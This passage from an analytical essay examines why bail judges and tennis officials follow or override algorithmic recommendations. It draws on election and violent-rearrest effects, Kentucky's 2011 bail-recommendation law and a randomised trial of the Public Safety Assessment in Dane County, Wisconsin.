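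Angelova and colleagues report that the reaction was concentrated among defendants recommended for release, but that may be only because they made up about 84 per cent of the main sample. The 5.2-point rise in their detention rate accounts for about 4.4 points of the overall 5.4-point rise. For the other 16 per cent to account for the remaining point, their detention rate must have risen by roughly 6 points. The estimates are imprecise, but this rough calculation suggests that judges became stricter with both groups to about the same extent. We would expect this if every defendant looked more dangerous to them, whereas judges who relied heavily on the algorithm's recommendation for cover would have become much stricter with defendants recommended for detention.

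Among the people judges released after the event, the misconduct rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues take this as a sign that judges did not pick out dangerous people for the extra detentions, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that. Suppose judges normally release 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released commit misconduct. After the event they detain another 5.4 people and choose well, so 30 per cent of them would have committed misconduct. The rate among the remaining releases would still fall by only about 1 point, which is too small to detect with a standard error of 2.5 points.

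Vivid memory explains this better, mainly because the reaction was so short and specific to the judge who handled the case. But a rise lasting a few shifts can't explain many of the city's harsh overrides, unless similar effects constantly follow less dramatic cases.

### Doctors, newspapers and bad outcomes

Angelova and colleagues compare the judges to delivery-room doctors. They cite a study by Singh, who found that after complications in one type of delivery, such as a caesarean, doctors were more likely to switch to the other type for the next patient, with worse results. These doctors faced no election and usually no reporters, but they may have feared a lawsuit, so it is also unclear whether they overreacted because of a vivid memory or fear of blame.

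They also cite Philippe and Ouss's study of media coverage and sentencing as evidence that news about crime or judicial errors can cause similar overreactions. This study is closer to the question of publicity, but a change in sentences after such news would be consistent with both mistakes and concern for reputation. A report about a murder makes murder easier to imagine and also reminds judges that reporters are watching. A report about a wrongful conviction makes innocence easier to imagine and also reminds judges that they can be blamed for harshness.

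### Before an election

An election puts a judge's job at stake on a date known long in advance, and it involves no vivid crime. Seventeen of the city's judges were up for re-election in competitive partisan contests in 2017, and 38 were not. Angelova and colleagues studied 38,953 bail hearings before these 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. The judges up for re-election heard 9,513 of the cases.

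The study used a difference-in-differences design. It measured how the decisions of judges facing re-election changed from one quarter to the next, and subtracted the change among the other judges. The two groups had very similar caseloads, with a felony charge in 43 per cent of each group's cases. Over the whole period, they released almost the same share of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining. The researchers checked whether the risk scores, felony charges or number of charges in the two groups' cases shifted around the election.

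Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election made fewer lenient overrides just before the election, when they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

This is the clearest sign in the city's records that judges' concern for their careers affects their decisions. Judges have no obvious reason to change their beliefs about risk with the electoral calendar. If a judge would release a certain kind of defendant in ordinary months, detain the same kind just before the vote and release them again afterwards, M has probably changed, not p. The effect also fits the idea of cover, because an opponent could campaign on a release that went wrong after a recommendation to detain.

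Fear of blame is a poor explanation for the many lenient overrides in ordinary months. Judges made fewer of them when career pressure rose, so that pressure must normally reduce lenient overrides. They must have another cause, such as misjudged risk, useful private information, disagreement with the officials' cut-off, or money bail that defendants unexpectedly paid.

The wish to show skill doesn't explain the lenient overrides well either. If judges were overriding the tool to impress voters, they should have done it more often before the election, but they did it less. They could still have been trying to impress a chief judge or their colleagues.

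Career pressure may still explain some harsh overrides. The election effect shows only that judges became more willing to detain defendants when the tool supported detention. In ordinary months, a judge mildly worried about blame may detain some people the tool recommended releasing, and a change in how judges treat high-risk defendants can't show how large that effect is.

### Could judges simply have tried harder?

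An election might make judges more careful as well as more afraid. A judge who expects scrutiny may read the report properly, notice a long record of arrests and see that the tool is right. Following the recommendation would then reflect better judgment, and the lenient overrides in ordinary months would look more like carelessness.

If judges were just trying harder, they should make fewer mistaken harsh overrides as well as fewer mistaken lenient ones. Extra effort might even lead to more overrides, because the high-skill judges seem to have done better than the tool by using facts it leaves out. The main effect Angelova and colleagues report is greater agreement with recommendations to detain, which fits fear of blame better.

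They also conclude from the misconduct results that this kind of public scrutiny doesn't lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively. The small change in misconduct is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because the election study counts misconduct among all defendants, including those in jail. Suppose the release rate among people recommended for detention fell by 10 percentage points. They are a fifth of all defendants, so judges would release 2 fewer people per 100 defendants. In the main sample, 29 per cent of people released against a recommendation to detain committed misconduct, so the change would prevent only about 0.6 cases per 100 defendants. That would be hard to detect whether judges chose those 2 people carefully or at random.

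A better test would compare judges with the tool at equal release rates, separately for the months before the election. Careful judges would come closer to the tool's misconduct rate or fall below it, while frightened judges would detain more people without ranking defendants any better. But the 17 judges heard only about 860 cases in an average quarter, about 170 of them with a recommendation to detain, so one election in one city would provide too few cases for a precise answer.

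It would also help to study a place where voters want more people released. The Appeal's *Harris County Judges May Face a Reckoning Over Bail on Election Day* describes one in Texas. A federal judge had ordered the county to release nearly everyone accused of a misdemeanour within 24 hours, whether or not they could pay bail. Fourteen of the 16 sitting misdemeanour judges fought the order, which cost taxpayers more than $6 million, and Democratic challengers made this a central issue. If career pressure drives decisions, judges facing these challengers should become more lenient as the vote approaches. If elections mainly increase effort, judges should become more accurate in both Harris County and the mid-Atlantic city, whatever voters prefer.

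Elections also differ in how much they threaten a judge. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government counts 18 states that use retention elections for their supreme courts, in which the sitting judge has no opponent. An opponent has a reason to search a judge's record for a release that went wrong. If fear of blame affects overrides, lenient ones should fall more before contested elections than before retention elections. Bail judges often take office under different rules from supreme court judges, so researchers would need to check the rules for each court.

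### Separating memory from blame

The most useful addition to the violent-rearrest study would be data on whether the press reported each case. A judge who handles a murder charge learns the details whether or not a newspaper prints them. Vivid memory is therefore the likelier cause if release rates fall equally after reported and unreported cases, but publicity matters if they fall only after reported ones. Newspapers tend to choose the most shocking crimes, so researchers would have to compare cases with similar charges and injuries. They could also look at days when a bigger story, such as a storm or a national election, pushed crime off the front page.

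Press coverage makes a crime more vivid as well as more public, so this comparison would be stronger combined with a second one, between the judge who released the defendant and the judge who handles the new charge after a violent rearrest. These are usually different people. The judge handling the new charge has the details fresh in mind but little to be blamed for, while the releasing judge is exposed to blame but may never see the new file. Judges work on a rota, so chance largely determines who handles the new charge. If the releasing judge becomes stricter and the other judge does not, the cause is probably fear of blame, and the reverse would point to memory. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because a judge who learns that someone they released has been charged with murder may also revise their beliefs about risk.

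Researchers could also ask whether judges react more strongly to a violent rearrest when their own election is near. A vivid crime should be about equally memorable at any time, but blame does a judge more harm in the months before a vote. This city has too few cases to test this. If the 51 first hearings had been spread evenly over the study's 41 months, about four would have fallen in the three months before the election, and perhaps one would have involved a judge facing voters. Counting every violent rearrest, not only each judge's first, would add cases, but a convincing answer would probably need records from many courts and several elections.

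## Kentucky: what changed when a score came with a recommendation

Elections and violent crimes can change how much blame a judge expects, but they can also change how carefully the judge reads a file or how easily a murder comes to mind. Kentucky provides a more direct test of whether recommendations protect judges' reputations, because the recommendation changed there while the risk score stayed the same. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level when, in June 2011, a new state law recommended releasing everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail. The law should have made little difference if recommendations only pass on information. Lenient decisions should have become more common if following a recommendation also protects a judge from blame.

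Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky introduced them at different times, so Albright could study the effect of each. The April 2025 version of the study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions made across the state between March 18, 2011, and June 30, 2013.

### A phone call and a risk level

Kentucky's judges usually make the first bail decision by phone. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer calls the judge and describes the defendant and the alleged incident, and the judge decides in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges. Kentucky also bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who can't afford bail can't pay a bondsman to post it.

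During the study period, officers used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a list of 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. A score of 5 or less counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Suppose a defendant has another case pending (7 points), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2), an earlier missed court date (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2). The score is 13, so the officer tells the judge the risk is moderate. An earlier felony conviction would add one point and raise the level to high. Judges heard only the level, so they could not distinguish a score of 13 from a score of 6.

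The law, House Bill 463, took effect on June 8, 2011. It recommended release without any payment, which Albright calls lenient bail, for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge overriding the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, yet before the law judges granted lenient bail in only 32 per cent. To match judges' existing decisions, legislators would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4. They recommended it for scores below 14, so judges could accept every risk level as accurate and still disagree with most of the new recommendations.

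### What the model predicts

Albright's model assumes that judges care only about criticism. A judge who sets money bail may face some criticism if the defendant stays in jail. If the defendant pays, gets out and commits misconduct, the judge faces none, because the strict decision looks right in hindsight. If the judge asks for no money, the defendant goes free, and any misconduct looks like the judge's mistake. The judge therefore sets money bail if

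chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × blame for detention

Suppose half of the defendants who get money bail can't pay it, and the judge counts each detention as a loss of 1. Money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5. If a defendant has a 12 per cent chance of misconduct and the judge counts the blame for it as a loss of 5, lenient bail has an expected loss of 0.6, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends lenient bail, and the judge can point to that recommendation if the defendant commits misconduct. If this reduces the blame from 5 to 4, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 0.48, and the judge releases the defendant without payment while still believing that the risk is 12 per cent.

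High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so their treatment should stay the same whether recommendations provide cover or only information.

### Two ways to measure the effect

In one analysis, Albright uses a difference-in-differences comparison like the one in the election study, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Albright finds that the rate of lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 16 percentage points from 31 per cent, an increase of roughly half.

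The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13, and adjusting for the charge, the county, the judge and the defendant's record made little difference to it. The rate for high-risk defendants hardly changed, which suggests that the rise did not come from a general turn towards leniency under House Bill 463, a reform of about 150 pages. Such a turn would probably have affected high-risk defendants too. The bill also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences so that a change in who was brought to jail would not be mistaken for a change in judges' decisions.

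Albright's comparison could include less than three months of decisions from before the law because Kentucky revised its formula in March 2011. The two groups show no sign of moving apart in those months, but a longer record would test this better.

Albright's other method, differences-in-discontinuities, compares defendants only at the boundary between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have nearly the same estimated risk, but after the law judges received a recommendation of lenient bail only for those with 13. Judges gave them lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often.

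The recommendation can't have caused all of that gap. The officer also described one defendant as moderate risk and the other as high risk, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rises from around 40 per cent to around 60 per cent at 14 points. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Since 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 per cent.

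The 50 per cent figure covers all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, while the 40 per cent figure covers those close to the boundary.

### Allowing for judges who had ignored the scores

Both figures could be too high. Before the law took effect in June 2011, officers and judges didn't have to discuss the risk level. Afterwards they did, so a judge who had been deciding without it got new information as well as a recommendation.

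Albright estimates how often this happened by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. Defendants with 5 and 6 points have different risk levels, but neither group had a recommendation before the law, and both were recommended for lenient bail after it. Any difference in how judges treat the two groups therefore shows how they respond to the risk level alone.

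| Gap in lenient bail (percentage points) | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between scores of 5 and 6, where only the level changes | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Between scores of 13 and 14, where the level and recommendation change | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

If every judge had used the levels all along, the gap between scores of 5 and 6 should have been the same in both periods. Before the law, it was 80 per cent as large as afterwards (7.9 divided by 9.9), so Albright concludes that judges had been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases.

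Before the law, judges considered the level in four-fifths of cases, and the gap between scores of 13 and 14 was 6.5 percentage points. Even if the level caused that entire gap, its effect would be 8.1 points once judges considered it in every case. Making judges consider the level therefore added at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves at least 4.6 for the recommendation itself. On a base of 16 per cent, 4.6 to 6.2 points is an increase of 30 to 40 per cent, which is Albright's main result.

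The lower end of this range depends on the 80 per cent figure, which is uncertain because it comes from a 2-point difference that is not statistically significant. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases before the law, new information could, by the same arithmetic, explain all 6.2 points.

Albright therefore ran another check, on people accused only of misdemeanours who had a score of zero. They had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases, so pointing out their low risk should have told judges almost nothing new. Yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than make judges notice the score.

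It is less clear that the recommendation changed decisions by reducing the blame judges might face. Before the law, judges set money bail for a third of these defendants, although they had no record and faced a minor charge. Some judges may have routinely set a standard amount for a given charge. A recommendation could interrupt that habit even in a judge who had never worried about newspaper coverage.

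### Cover, habit or respect for the law

Albright's description of the mechanism has become more cautious. In a March 2024 version, Albright wrote that recommendations reduce the consequences of visible mistakes for judges "by providing them reputational cover". The April 2025 abstract refers instead to reducing judges' "liability", although the text of that version still mentions reputational cover. In a newer abstract, Albright describes the results as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". This broadest wording is the closest to what the study can show, because its design separates the recommendation from the risk level but can't separate blame from the other reasons a recommendation might influence a judge.

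One of those reasons is that the recommendation itself could give judges information about risk. Kentucky's levels ranked defendants without giving a probability, so a judge who heard "moderate" had to guess how much risk that meant. When the legislature recommended releasing moderate-risk defendants, a judge could reasonably infer that fewer of them got into trouble than the word suggested, which would correct a prediction mistake. Albright's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that the recommendation adds no information about risk for a judge who already knows the level.

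Another possible explanation is effort. After the law, a judge who set money bail for a low-risk defendant had to explain why. In the example above, suppose having to give a reason raises the burden of money bail on the judge from 0.5 to 0.65. The burden of lenient bail is still 0.6, so the judge now chooses it, although the blame for a failed release has not changed. Saying "flight risk" takes a second or two, but even that small effort can matter to a judge who is almost indifferent between the two options and has more calls waiting.

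If a recommendation protects judges from blame, it should matter more for riskier defendants, because judges are blamed only if something goes wrong. The effort of giving a reason is the same for every defendant. In Albright's estimates, the rise was 14.8 points for defendants with a score of 0 and 10.1 points for those with a score of 13, so it did not grow with risk. This is only weak evidence for effort or habit, because the rise at each score also depends on how many judges were close to changing their decision.

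Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature. A judge who thinks elected lawmakers should decide how much risk the state accepts would adopt a higher release threshold out of respect for the law. Albright cites a report that after attempts at bail reform in New York City, judges there routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. Some of those judges may have been shifting the blame, and others may have been describing their legal duty accurately.

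Recommendations may matter a great deal even to officials who don't face elections. Albright cites a study by Hausman of U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release. Immigration officers do, however, have superiors who might blame them. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so Hausman's study can't show how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations.

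The Kentucky law also tested only half of the theory of cover, because it recommended leniency for some defendants and nothing for the rest. So it provides no direct evidence that a judge expects extra blame after releasing someone against a recommendation to detain. On that point Albright relies on anecdotes, such as a school therapist's reluctance to let someone go after an algorithm had rated them high risk. The fall in lenient overrides before the mid-Atlantic city's election is better evidence. Albright also suggests that judges in that city may have become stricter after a violent rearrest because errors had worse consequences.

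### When a recommendation becomes the normal choice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show why the explanations are so hard to tell apart. In their model, a decision-maker who makes a mistake suffers an extra loss if the mistake went against the recommendation. Let J be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and F the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct. Let a be the extra loss from a failed release that went against a recommendation to detain, and b the extra loss from a needless detention that went against a recommendation to release. The release thresholds are then:

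| Recommendation | Release threshold | With J = 1, F = 4, a = 5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | J / (J + F) | 20% |
| Detain | J / (J + F + a) | 10% |
| Release | (J + b) / (J + F + b) | 33% |

With these numbers, a judge releases a defendant with a 25 per cent risk if the recommendation is to release, but detains the same defendant if there is no recommendation. The judge releases a defendant with a 15 per cent risk unless the recommendation is to detain.

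McLaughlin and Spiess give two possible reasons for the extra losses. Overriding a recommendation could lead to an audit or a backlash. Or the decision-maker could treat the recommendation as the normal choice and feel a loss from departing from it more keenly than an equal gain. This second reason comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point, and it would apply even to a judge with no audience. Both reasons lead to the same formulas, so a researcher who measured a judge's thresholds perfectly still could not tell which one was at work.

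Their model also leads to a different explanation from Albright's for the rise in leniency in Kentucky. The law recommended release, so only b applies, which makes needless detentions worse for judges than before but leaves the penalty for failed releases unchanged. Public blame is an unlikely source of the added penalty, because nobody can see that a particular detention was needless. It could come from a supervisor who counts overrides or from a judge's private discomfort at rejecting the normal choice. Judges may therefore have felt some pressure to follow the recommendation, in addition to or instead of some protection when they followed it.

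Whatever its source, the extra loss can make decisions worse, because a judge who has good private information may ignore it to avoid departing from the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving no recommendation when the algorithm is least certain. Kentucky, for example, could have recommended release for the lowest scores and left judges to decide on those just below 14. Albright points out that judges' reluctance to depart from the recommendation can be useful if they and policymakers disagree about which errors matter most. Kentucky's legislators wanted judges to set less money bail, and the recommendation moved decisions in that direction.

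### Most of the disagreement remained

Judges still overrode a large share of the recommendations after the law. Adding Albright's estimated increases to the rates before the law gives a rough estimate of that share.

| Defendants recommended for lenient bail | Lenient bail before | Estimated rise | Lenient bail after | Harsh overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 16 points | about 47% | about 53% |
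| Score of 13 | 18% | 10 points | about 28% | about 72% |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 15 points | about 75% | about 25% |
| Score of 0, misdemeanour charge only | 66% | 15 points | about 81% | about 19% |

Judges could have had cover from the recommendation and still made this many harsh overrides. Judge B, in the earlier example, had cover from a recommendation to release but still detained anyone whose risk was above 17 per cent. Kentucky's judges may also have disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to accept, or overestimated the danger. The overrides in the last row are the hardest to defend as good prediction. About a fifth of people with a minor charge and no recorded risk factors got money bail, against the recommendation. Some of them may have worried the judge for reasons outside the 12 questions.

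Some judges also responded to the law more than others. The effects of risk tools depend on how judges use them, although reformers hope the tools will standardize decisions (Stevenson and Doleac 2018). In the March 2024 version of the study, Albright found that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, so the gap in lenient bail between white and Black defendants with the same score grew. Albright suggested that judges may expect less protection from political criticism in more racially mixed places. That is possible, but judges there could also have had firmer habits, more pessimistic beliefs or less sympathy with the law.

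The change did not last. Before Albright, the law professor Megan Stevenson studied House Bill 463 in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that release without bail rose 13 points in the first months, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also noticed judges overriding the tool's findings. Albright's data end in June 2013, so the estimate of 30 to 40 per cent is an average over the first two years.

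The legislature's recommendation would have been as good an excuse in 2016 as in 2011, so the cover it gave judges does not explain this fading. That cover could have weakened if released defendants committed crimes and critics blamed the judges anyway, or if the public forgot about the law. But this requires a further explanation of why the cover weakened, and *The Intercept*'s account offers no evidence for one.

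Explanations based on effort and habit more naturally predict that the effect would fade. A judge finds giving a reason a nuisance the first few times, then starts saying "flight risk" without thinking. Judges pay attention to a new recommendation, then return to old routines as the novelty wears off. Their respect for the legislature might fade too, if nobody checked whether they were following its advice.

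Misjudged risk can also explain why judges went back to their old habits. The law led judges to release more people without bail, so they presumably heard about more failed releases. A judge who accepted in 2011 that moderate-risk defendants were fairly safe could sincerely have changed that view by 2016. If so, correcting judges' beliefs once would not have a lasting effect unless someone kept showing them the full results.

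The effect may have faded partly for reasons unrelated to judges' motives. In July 2013, Kentucky replaced its own formula with the Public Safety Assessment, so judges in 2016 were using a different tool than in 2011. To learn why the effect shrank, a researcher would need to compare the same judges before and after the switch and check whether their response had already weakened by then.

### Tennis umpires and public correction

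Albright's estimates cover bail decisions but not whether the extra people released came to court, so we can't tell from them whether the recommendation made judges more accurate or just less strict. In professional tennis, researchers can measure both officials' calls and their accuracy, because cameras record where every ball landed.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied the introduction of Hawk-Eye review in 2006. Hawk-Eye is a camera system that locates a ball's bounce with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Players could now challenge an official's call, and a screen in the stadium showed whether the official was right. Hawk-Eye had recorded some tournaments before players could make challenges, so Almog and colleagues could compare officials' first calls with where Hawk-Eye showed the ball had bounced, in 109 matches without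 review and 589 with it. The results below come from a November 2026 revision of the paper.

Officials became more willing to call close balls "in". Before review, they wrongly called "in" on about 25 per cent of balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. The rate of wrong "out" calls on balls that landed just inside the line was 4.1 points lower. Across all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate was 1.1 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

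So officials were about as accurate as before, but they made a different mix of mistakes. In bail terms, they had changed their threshold without getting worse at judging. The bail studies can examine this distinction only indirectly because of the selective labels problem.

The change probably happened because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to undo. Correcting a wrong "in" call settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that too. A simple wish to avoid correction would not explain the change well, because officials moved towards wrong "in" calls, which reviews corrected about 34 per cent of the time, compared with only 22 per cent for wrong "out" calls.

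Their calls also changed within a match. After a review overturned an "out" call, officials were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls "in" than after a review upheld an "out" call. After a review overturned an "in" call, they shifted towards "out" by 6.7 points, though that estimate is less certain. Like judges after a violent rearrest, they moved away from the kind of mistake they had just seen. They may have been embarrassed, or they may have learned where they were going wrong.

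Almog and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate concern for reputation from learning, or from a wish to avoid the extra ruling. Television commentators could already use Hawk-Eye replays to expose officials' mistakes before 2006. Review made the exposure immediate, but it also changed the result of the point. Review was not randomly assigned to tournaments, and when the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without it, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

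Knowing the right answer therefore lets researchers measure skill, but it does not identify the motive. For that, they need to change who is watching and keep everything else the same. Almog and colleagues cite two experiments by Almog that come closer to this. In one, people disregarded AI recommendations out of concern for their image, even when other people's opinions had no effect on their pay. In the other, workers relied less on AI, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they were using it. This is the wish to show skill from Weitzner's model, and it counteracts the incentive to follow a recommendation for cover.

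## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomised trial in which the tool may be the one that errs

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes the city of Madison, provides evidence that judges' overrides sometimes correct a tool's errors, or a recommendation attached to the tool that is too strict. In the court studies so far, following the tool has usually looked like the better choice, and the puzzle has been why judges override it.

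### Odd and even case numbers

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at first bail hearings. Staff printed the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history for the judge and both lawyers only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not manipulate them, so the method worked much like random assignment.

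The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, explain that the procedure for refusing bail was too burdensome to use, so a judge who wanted to keep someone in jail set a high cash bail. State law limited cash bail to the amount needed to bring the defendant back to court, and judges were supposed to use other conditions to protect the public.

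Court commissioners hold these hearings, and one of them, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. The trial therefore mainly shows how one person used the tool.

The most detailed analysis is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). It covers 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial, and counts only each defendant's first hearing. Of these defendants, 18 per cent missed a court date, 25 per cent had a new offence on record and 5 per cent had a new violent offence.

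### How often the judge agreed with the tool

Staff calculated a recommendation in every case, so researchers can also measure how often the judge agreed with recommendations that nobody in court had seen. The percentages below are based on counts reported by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Tool not shown | Tool shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
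| Signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Share of cash bail recommendations not followed | 57% | 48% |
| Share of signature bond recommendations not followed | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing judges the tool's recommendations raised their agreement with them by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. It changed which defendants got cash bail but hardly changed how many did.

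The two override rates, 48 and 11 per cent, are close to those in the mid-Atlantic city. The pattern was reversed in the Utah trial of the same tool, where judges overrode lenient recommendations far more often than strict ones. The PSA is scored identically in both states, so the difference more likely comes from local recommendations and custom. Dane County was already lenient before the trial. Greiner and colleagues cite a county study in which 72 per cent of arrestees between 2012 and 2016 received only a signature bond.

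### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong decision. One is a missed risk, where the judge grants a signature bond and misconduct follows. The other is needless bail, where the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have committed no misconduct on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, no one can count the cases of needless bail. But because the tool was provided at random, researchers can work out whether showing it raised or lowered the number.

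Counts in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an earlier analysis of the same 1,891 cases, show how this works for new offences.

| | Tool not shown | Tool shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Missed risks were 1.1 percentage points lower with the tool. Let W be the percentage of all defendants who would have committed no new offence on a signature bond. W is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because they were formed at random. Needless bail was W − 52.4 without the tool and W − 53.1 with it, so it was 0.7 points lower with the tool, whatever W is. Together, these reductions mean that the share of cases with a wrong decision was just under 2 points lower when the tool was available, but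 this difference could easily be due to chance.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in wrong decisions, using slightly updated data and adjusting for defendants' characteristics. The tool's presence did not make the judge's overrides noticeably better or worse either.

The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the choice between cash bail and a signature bond, which is not quite true here. Greiner and colleagues report that when the judge did not specify a level of supervision, pretrial staff used the tool's recommended level if the tool had been shown and their own judgment otherwise. Closer supervision might itself prevent some missed court dates.

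### What the tool would have done alone

The trial had no group of defendants for whom the tool decided. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare the tool with the judge, because only the cases where the two disagree affect the comparison. Among cases where the judge did not see the tool's output, the two disagreed in 284. The judge granted a signature bond in 195 of these, so the outcome is known. In the other 89 the judge set cash bail, and nobody knows what would have happened on a signature bond.

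Suppose that 60 of the 195 committed a new offence and 135 did not. The tool would have imposed needless bail on those 135. At best, it would have spared the other 89 from needless bail, so it would have produced at least 46 more cases of needless bail than the judge. But it would also have correctly imposed bail on the 60 who offended. Depending on how the 89 would have behaved without bail, the tool could have made anywhere from 14 fewer wrong decisions in total than the judge to 164 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining both halves of the trial.

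Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool alone would have led to significantly more needless bail than the judge's decisions, with no significant difference in missed risks. For violent offences, it would also have led to more wrong decisions in total. For new offences of any kind, the version published in 2025 found a clear difference in total wrong decisions only among non-white defendants.

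The result depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a missed risk. If needless bail is r times as bad, a judge should release anyone whose risk is below r / (1 + r). The table gives the release threshold for each published value of r.

| Outcome | Judge clearly better than the tool if r is at least | Equivalent release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 | 62% |
| New offence | 1.78 | 64% |
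| New violent offence | 0.35 | 26% |

Few officials would knowingly release someone with a 60 per cent chance of a new offence. At a threshold of 20 per cent (r = 0.25), the data cannot show whether the judge or the tool was better on any of the three outcomes. They also do not show that the tool was better at any value of r from 0.01 to 100.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which a judge should follow the PSA. They found them only among defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new offences. Their deliberately cautious rule is to follow the tool only where doing so would help even under the worst assumptions about the missing outcomes, so it leaves out cases where the tool might well be better. They also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, on the same facts. It too would have imposed more needless bail than the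 judge, though newer models might do better.

### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on the whole trial after two years of follow-up. Showing the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a new-offence score of 5, for example, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the tool was shown, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. Greater use of bail of $500 or less accounted for 11 of those 13 percentage points.

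These changes had no measurable effect on outcomes. New offences followed in 28 per cent of cases with the tool and 27 per cent without it. Violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The first is that the PSA sorted defendants poorly in this county, since people with high and low missed-court scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. But those rates cover anyone who spent at least a day out of jail, and high scorers, who got cash bail more often, may have had less time out of jail to miss a hearing. The rates may therefore understate the tool's accuracy.

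The second reason is that bail made little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would commit misconduct on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The other 95 per cent would behave the same way under either. This makes it harder to say which decisions are correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for someone who would reoffend either way, even though it does not prevent the offence, and they acknowledge this limitation.

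It also suggests that their measure favours leniency. When needless bail and missed risks count equally, giving everyone a signature bond leads to fewer wrong decisions than the judge made if fewer than half of those given cash bail would have reoffended without it. In the group where the judge did not see the tool, 22 per cent of defendants with cash bail had a new offence anyway. Because bail deterred so few people, that figure would probably have stayed below half on signature bonds. Giving everyone a signature bond would then have led to fewer wrong decisions than following either the judge or the tool.

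The county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, before these results were available, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019) in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The Access to Justice Lab has also worked on evaluating the tool in two Iowa counties, as described in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018), and it plans to report combined results from its trials. The missed-court score shows signs of trouble elsewhere. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) advise limiting the score's use in decisions about services and recommend that the county monitor overrides and their effects.

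### Why the mid-Atlantic city gave the opposite answer

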